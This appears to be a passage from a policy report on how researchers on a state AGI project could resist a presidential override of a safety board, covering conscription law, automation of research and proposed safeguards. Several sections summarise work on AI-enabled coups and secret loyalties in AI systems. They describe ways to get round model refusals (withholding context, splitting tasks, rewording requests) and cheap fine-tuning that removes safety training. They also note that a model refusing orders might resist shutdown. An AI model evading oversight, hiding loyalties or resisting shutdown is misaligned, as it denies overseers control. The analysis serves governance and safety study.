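A scientist who is a commissioned officer must obey any lawful order. Military courts presume that an order is lawful, and they don't accept conscience alone as a defence. If Congress had forbidden training without the board's approval, she might argue that the order to restart was illegal, but she would have to do so at her own court martial. She may not strike or join a military union. It is also an offence for a commissioned officer to use "contemptuous words" about the president, so she would need to word any explanation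 carefully, even one that contained no secrets.

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. They were to advise the Army for about 120 hours a year. All four volunteered, and nothing suggests that the Army wanted a hold over their companies. For most of the year they were civilians who could quit their jobs.

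A larger version of the scheme could make refusal harder. After declaring a national emergency, a president can call reservists to active duty for up to two years without their consent. If several hundred AI researchers had accepted commissions, he could order those who resigned from a state project to return to it in uniform. The physicists who refused commissions in 1943 feared that officers would control their science. A researcher who accepted one today might also be giving up her right to leave.

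Orders are a poor way to get good research, because a commander may be unable to tell whether slow progress is due to a hard problem or a lack of effort. Still, coerced scientists have done valuable work. The Soviet engineer Andrei Tupolev designed a successful bomber during the Second World War while he was a prisoner of the secret police.

### Whether Congress could draft researchers

The Supreme Court held in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918) that the Thirteenth Amendment does not bar military conscription, and that Congress's power to raise armies includes the power to compel citizens to serve in them. But a president cannot start a draft alone. *The Selective Service System and Draft Registration* (Congressional Research Service, 2017) explains that the authority to induct people expired in 1973. Congress would have to pass a new law to restore it.

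Men aged 18 to 25 must still register for the draft. ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026) reported in June that the government would begin registering them automatically in December, under an act of Congress. The Selective Service withdrew its proposed rules for the change on 23 July, according to Hasbrouck (2026), *Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration*. Automatic registration does not authorise the government to call anyone up, and a list of men under 26 would miss most senior AI researchers.

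The US has drafted people for their skills before. In 1950 Congress authorised a special draft of doctors and dentists that included men in their forties. Since the late 1980s the government has had an unused plan to draft health workers of both sexes. In 2003 the head of the Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, proposed registering men and women up to the age of 34 and recording their skills, so that the military could call up computer specialists and linguists. The Pentagon did not adopt the proposal. Congress later asked a national commission to consider drafting people with technical skills regardless of age or sex. In 2020 the commission instead recommended a reserve of volunteers with such skills.

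Congress has been more reluctant to conscript civilians for civilian work. President Roosevelt asked for a national service law in 1944, but Congress never passed one. The wartime government had to rely on threatening to end men's draft deferments. In May 1946, President Truman asked for power to draft striking railway workers into the Army. The House agreed the same day, by 306 votes to 13, but the strike ended and the Senate refused.

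A law to draft AGI researchers would therefore probably have to put them in uniform and assign them to the laboratory, as the Army did with the Special Engineer Detachment at Los Alamos. Congress could pass one quickly if it believed a rival was about to win a race to AGI. But even a few weeks of debate would warn the researchers, and those most opposed to the work could resign and leave the country before the law took effect. The president would also need a majority in both houses, so Congress could refuse to help enforce an override it opposed.

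### China's travel limits

China seems to have gone further than the United States in restricting AI researchers' travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported in March 2025 that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, had to hand over their passports.

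Outsiders cannot easily tell how many people these limits cover, or how strictly officials apply them. But Chinese law does let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country on national security grounds, and it requires people who leave jobs involving state secrets to get permission to travel abroad for a period afterward.

None of these reports suggests that China forbids researchers to resign. A DeepSeek engineer without a passport could presumably still join another Chinese company. The travel limits keep knowledge inside the country, but they also leave an engineer who objects with worse alternatives, because every remaining employer is subject to the same government, which could direct nearly any laboratory in China.

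The United States has narrower controls of the same kind. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981) the Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Some intelligence staff may not work for foreign governments until 30 months after they leave. Since October 2022, Americans have also needed a licence to help with some advanced chip production in China, which led some engineers there to leave their jobs. These rules would hardly restrict a researcher who left an American AGI project because she thought nobody should build the system yet.

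## Automated research and proposals to preserve staff leverage

Most civilian researchers could lawfully quit a state AGI project, but the government would still have the model they had built and could use it to help build the next one. Earlier weapons projects could not use what they had built to replace departing staff. After most of the theorists left Los Alamos in 1946, designing better bombs still required human scientists.

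### What researchers leave behind

After a walkout, the government would still have the AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, and could use the model to do some of the work of those who left. Companies now run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. If 40 of 100 researchers resigned, the other 60 could have agents write code, run experiments and trace faults. Agents can also supply practical knowledge that people once had to get from colleagues, and a project can more easily lose an engineer if an agent can give the same advice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes teams that used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people came in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours.

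A rough calculation shows the effect on *m*, the months of delay that a walkout would cause. Let *T* be the number of months the full staff would need to do all the remaining work themselves, *h* the share of that work that still needs people, and *q* the share of the people who leave. If agents do everything else without holding up the project, and those who stay divide the leavers' work among themselves, then

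*m* = *h* × *T* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose a year of work remains and half the staff leave. If people must do all the work, the delay is 12 months. If AI agents can do three-quarters of it, the delay is 3 months. In the earlier example of a three-month halt, the president would concede only if a walkout would cause more than six months' delay, so he would concede in the first case but not the second.

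### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. In October, without human intervention, they completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks also changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

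Agents are also taking on more of the work around training. In September, OpenAI reported that its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs had increased notably since January. People who can keep a very large run stable are among the hardest to replace, so this trend weakens the leverage of a walkout, although monitoring a run is easier than rescuing one that has started to fail.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to The Rundown AI, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one example, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested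 a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. The percentage is not comparable with OpenAI's, which covers only tasks that its staff chose to delegate.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied AI's effect on overall progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, though the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was also studying a company that still had its researchers, and a team that had just lost its best people might get much less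 out of the same agents.

### What the figures leave out

A president could not work out *m* from any of these numbers. Someone has to divide the research into tasks, notice the failures and do the rest, so a project whose agents finish 46 per cent of short tasks would not necessarily be able to lose 46 per cent of its staff. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a human to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

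The evidence on choosing a research direction is weaker. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes research from engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training. In one experiment on research, the company asked Claude to choose the next step in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's score against human researchers rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. But BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* explains that the sessions stopped just before the researcher took a wrong turn, so the score is weak evidence of who chooses better in general. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste to pick the most important problems.

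People's lead over AI agents in research ideas may be shrinking. OpenAI's researchers said that people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped generate key insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers still complained about agents' judgement, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

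The companies' figures also don't show how quickly a project could rebuild a team. The closest evidence is a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, in which the median respondent would hypothetically trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. A manager making that trade would presumably keep the strongest people, but they might be among those who leave in a walkout. A more direct test would be to send the ten most experienced researchers on leave for a month and see how far the work fell behind. A government could do this under cover of an ordinary holiday policy, and would then know which researchers it could do without.

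### Leaders who need fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a wider danger. People trying to seize power have always needed many others, including soldiers to fight and officials to run the state, and have sometimes failed because those others refused. AI systems that could do these jobs would remove this restraint. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to stage a coup in an established democracy.

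"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make it easier for a small group to seize power. Leaders could deploy AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that other people fail to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to abilities such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Automated research makes a secret loyalty easier to hide. If building one takes ten engineers, any of them might report it, but if AI agents write the code, a leader may need to trust only one or two people.

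A president who overrides a safety board is not staging a coup and may sincerely believe that the board is wrong. But automation would help him too, because he would need fewer researchers to finish the model and later fewer officials to use it. Lovely makes the same point about the researchers, who are trying to build their own replacements. If they succeed, he writes, "your leverage goes away first, then ours". He expects full automation of AI research to take longer than some in the industry predict, and urges researchers to think carefully about how to use their leverage while they have it.

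The coup argument concerns AI systems that can replace nearly everyone whose refusal matters. Until agents can do that, which today's cannot, a leader still needs some people, and they may have strong leverage.

### The last experts

OpenAI expects that as automation advances, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. In the formula for delay, *h* would be small, but all other work would have to wait for the people doing those tasks. If agents do three-quarters of a year's work and 90 per cent of the remaining experts leave, the delay is 27 months. Getting nine people out of ten to resign is also much easier than getting 900 out of 1,000, because ten people can meet in one room and see who is willing.

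Alex Turner's plan at Google relied on this kind of scarcity. But a small group is also easier to buy off. According to Lovely, when DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, Google responded by raising pay and share awards for them and their staff, and they stayed. A government could offer ten people far more each than it could offer 1,000, and could choose them for their loyalty.

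The experts' position would also be unstable, because a new model may make someone who is now irreplaceable easy to replace within months. Some of the tasks left to people may need authority more than skill. An official can approve a larger training run without understanding it, although he may choose badly. OpenAI adds that computing power may become a more important limit on progress as other bottlenecks ease. If the project is already waiting for computers, which the government controls, losing a few people causes less delay.

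So staff leverage will probably fall overall, but a few people may have an unusual amount of it for a while, and they may not realise this until they have lost it.

### Models that refuse

If agents take over work from people who could have refused it, developers could train the agents to refuse as well. Anthropic has tried to do this. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the model should behave and notes that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed many people's help. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic itself makes the request.

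An AI model that refuses a request has no income or security clearance to lose. Granovetter's problem, in which each person waits for others to act first, also hardly arises, because every copy has the same weights, and if one copy refuses a request, most of the others will too. But the government also has only one set of weights to change. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a government that held the weights could do much more than those researchers, who had only the access of ordinary customers.

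The Pentagon has reportedly asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse, and Google's classified contract requires the company to help adjust its model's safety settings on request. The military has an ordinary reason to want this, since a bomb-disposal unit can't use a model that won't discuss explosives. But a model that rarely refuses would also be more likely to help carry out an override, even if nobody intended that.

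Officials might be able to get around a model's refusals without retraining it. An agent has only the information in its instructions and in the files it can open. A manager could leave the board's vote out of both, or divide the work so that each copy handled a harmless-looking piece, much as the young soldiers at Los Alamos punched numbers without knowing what they meant. He could also reword a request until a copy accepted it. A model's refusal also causes no scandal, because nobody resigns. For refusals to draw attention, the project would have to send a record of each one to the safety board automatically.

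A model that stops work whenever it judges an order illegitimate could also be unsafe, because it might be mistaken or tricked, and might resist a proper order to shut down. Developers could instead train agents to follow a narrower rule, such as not starting a training run without a code from the board. A lock on the computers could enforce the same rule without relying on the model's judgement. In either case, the president could order technicians to remove the safeguard, and would fail only if they all refused. Model refusals may therefore give staff more time, but they cannot replace staff who are willing to refuse.

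### Bargaining while staff are scarce

Researchers would have the most bargaining power before a state project began, because the government could not start without a team. But the government might have little reason to keep its promises once AI agents did most of the work. When DeepMind's founders sold their company in 2014, Google agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI they built. According to Lovely, the board met once, in 2015. A promise to researchers would last longer if it were written into a statute, or if someone outside the government held the money or documents needed to enforce it.

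One proposal would slow the staff's loss of leverage. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the safety board to limit the authority of automated research systems and require more human oversight as those systems speed up the work. The project might, for example, require a named researcher to approve each large experiment and explain its result. This would keep the staff harder to replace, because *h* could not fall to zero. But it would slow the project even when there was no dispute, and a president who feared China would want to drop it. He could also meet the requirement without real oversight by naming researchers who approved everything.

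### Resignation terms agreed before joining

In 1943, Robert Bacher wrote a resignation letter that would take effect if the Army militarised Los Alamos. Researchers joining a state project could do the same as a group, each signing a letter that would take effect if the president overrode the board. An outside trustee would hold the letters and tell the government how many there were, without giving names, so the president would know the size of the threat before deciding. The letters would also make coordination easier, because nobody would have to resign first.

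A president could avoid triggering the letters by never formally overriding the board. He could replace its members until it voted to continue, or classify the vote so that most signatories never heard of it. The letters should therefore also take effect if he dismisses a member for voting to halt, and the law should require the board to notify every signatory of the vote within a day. He could still refuse to hire anyone who had signed. He would lose many of the best people at the start, but this would matter very little once AI agents could do their work.

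Signatories might also change their minds. A letter written three years earlier doesn't bind someone who now thinks the work is safe, or who has children at school near the laboratory. If the signatories are federal employees, a prosecutor could call their plan an agreement to strike, so the scheme would be safer for company employees.

### A right to refuse on moral grounds

DeepMind's British union has asked for an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. On a state project, such a right would let someone who objected to one step refuse it and keep her salary and clearance. It would also lower the threshold for refusing, since she would lose much less by being the first.

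A US federal statute already gives prison staff and contractors a similar right to decline to take part in executions if doing so would violate their moral or religious convictions. The government still carried out 13 executions between July 2020 and January 2021 because enough other people were willing to take part. On an AGI project, a manager could likewise give a refused task to a colleague or an AI agent.

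If researchers refused to work on one dangerous model, the project might also move its resources, such as computing power, to another. Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the training work the company analysed, the computing power assigned to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed computing power.

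The right to refuse would have more influence if refusals counted towards a decision. For example, a step could go back to the board if a third of the people assigned to it refused. A president could defeat this rule by putting only willing people on sensitive teams. This would be easier once people had used the right, because they would have identified themselves as unwilling.

### Dissent channels that must reach a decision

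Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a channel for safety complaints should have to resolve them, not just pass them on. A surrogate would represent each complainant, who could then stay anonymous. The channel would help warnings reach the people in charge. It could also help staff coordinate if a surrogate who received ten similar complaints from different buildings could tell each complainant about the other nine.

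The State Department has had a Dissent Channel since 1971, and its policy planning staff normally reply within 30 to 60 working days. In January 2017 about 1,000 diplomats and other staff used it to oppose President Trump's ban on travel from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go". So a duty to reply does not make anyone change a policy. On an AGI project the reply might also come too late, since 30 working days is six weeks and the training run might finish in three weeks. To prevent this, the disputed step would have to wait for the decision. Limiting the wait to, say, ten days would keep people from using complaints to stop the project indefinitely.

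For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a system modelled on CRITIC, which the government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. According to a declassified report, in its first year CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In 1979 any official could write a CRITIC message, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. On an AGI project, whoever transmitted the warnings could hold them up, and so could the president's aides.

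A president who had read the warning and disagreed with it could make the complaints channel ineffective by choosing who ruled on complaints. The safety board should appoint that person instead, although this would not help if the president had already replaced the board.

### Cleared routes to Congress

Whistleblower laws already let some staff take secrets to Congress, but often only through an inspector general or the head of the agency. A better process would let researchers speak directly to named committee staff already cleared for the project. It should stay open to researchers for a few years after they leave. Otherwise, those who resigned over a classified test would lose their best chance to explain it just as they became free to speak.

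Hastings-Woodhouse would also make it easier to qualify for protection. The 2013 law for employees of defence contractors covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger" to the public. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The change would matter to a researcher whose tests suggested a small chance of disaster but could not show exactly how it would happen.

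This route would mainly increase *s*, the political damage to the president, and people with power over the budget would learn what had happened. It would have little effect on *m*. The president might respond by telling as few members of Congress as possible. For the most sensitive covert actions, the law already lets him limit notice to eight members, and he could ask for the same rule here. He could also claim that the test results were privileged.

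Congress might agree with him. Michael Hayden said that in 2004 congressional leaders supported continuing the surveillance programme. Agreement would be a failure for the researchers but not necessarily for democracy, because elected members would have heard the evidence before deciding.

### A guaranteed outside option

Researchers would be freer to leave if they knew they could still earn a living. Before the project began, Congress could fund a private trust to pay two years' salary to anyone who resigned after an override. For 200 researchers at $1 million a year, this would cost at most $400 million, less than half of the $1 billion that each month of delay cost the government in the earlier example. Universities could also agree to hold posts for them, since university posts made it easier for physicists to refuse work on the hydrogen bomb in 1950.

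The trust should pay out only if the president overrides the board, not if the board halts the work. Otherwise it would help staff who wanted to punish the board for a pause, as OpenAI's staff might have done in 2023. Congress would have to pay the whole sum in advance, because it could later refuse to provide the money. If the government only promised to pay, a researcher might have to sue for the money and wait years for a judgment.

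A president could not easily take money from a private trust, but he could keep the researchers from getting the jobs by revoking their clearances, which courts would rarely restore, and threatening companies that hired them. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, many companies would take such a threat seriously. A company whose own AI agents did most of its research would also have less reason to hire anyone. Two years' pay might persuade someone with savings to leave, but a 28-year-old who expected no further work in the field would probably want much more.
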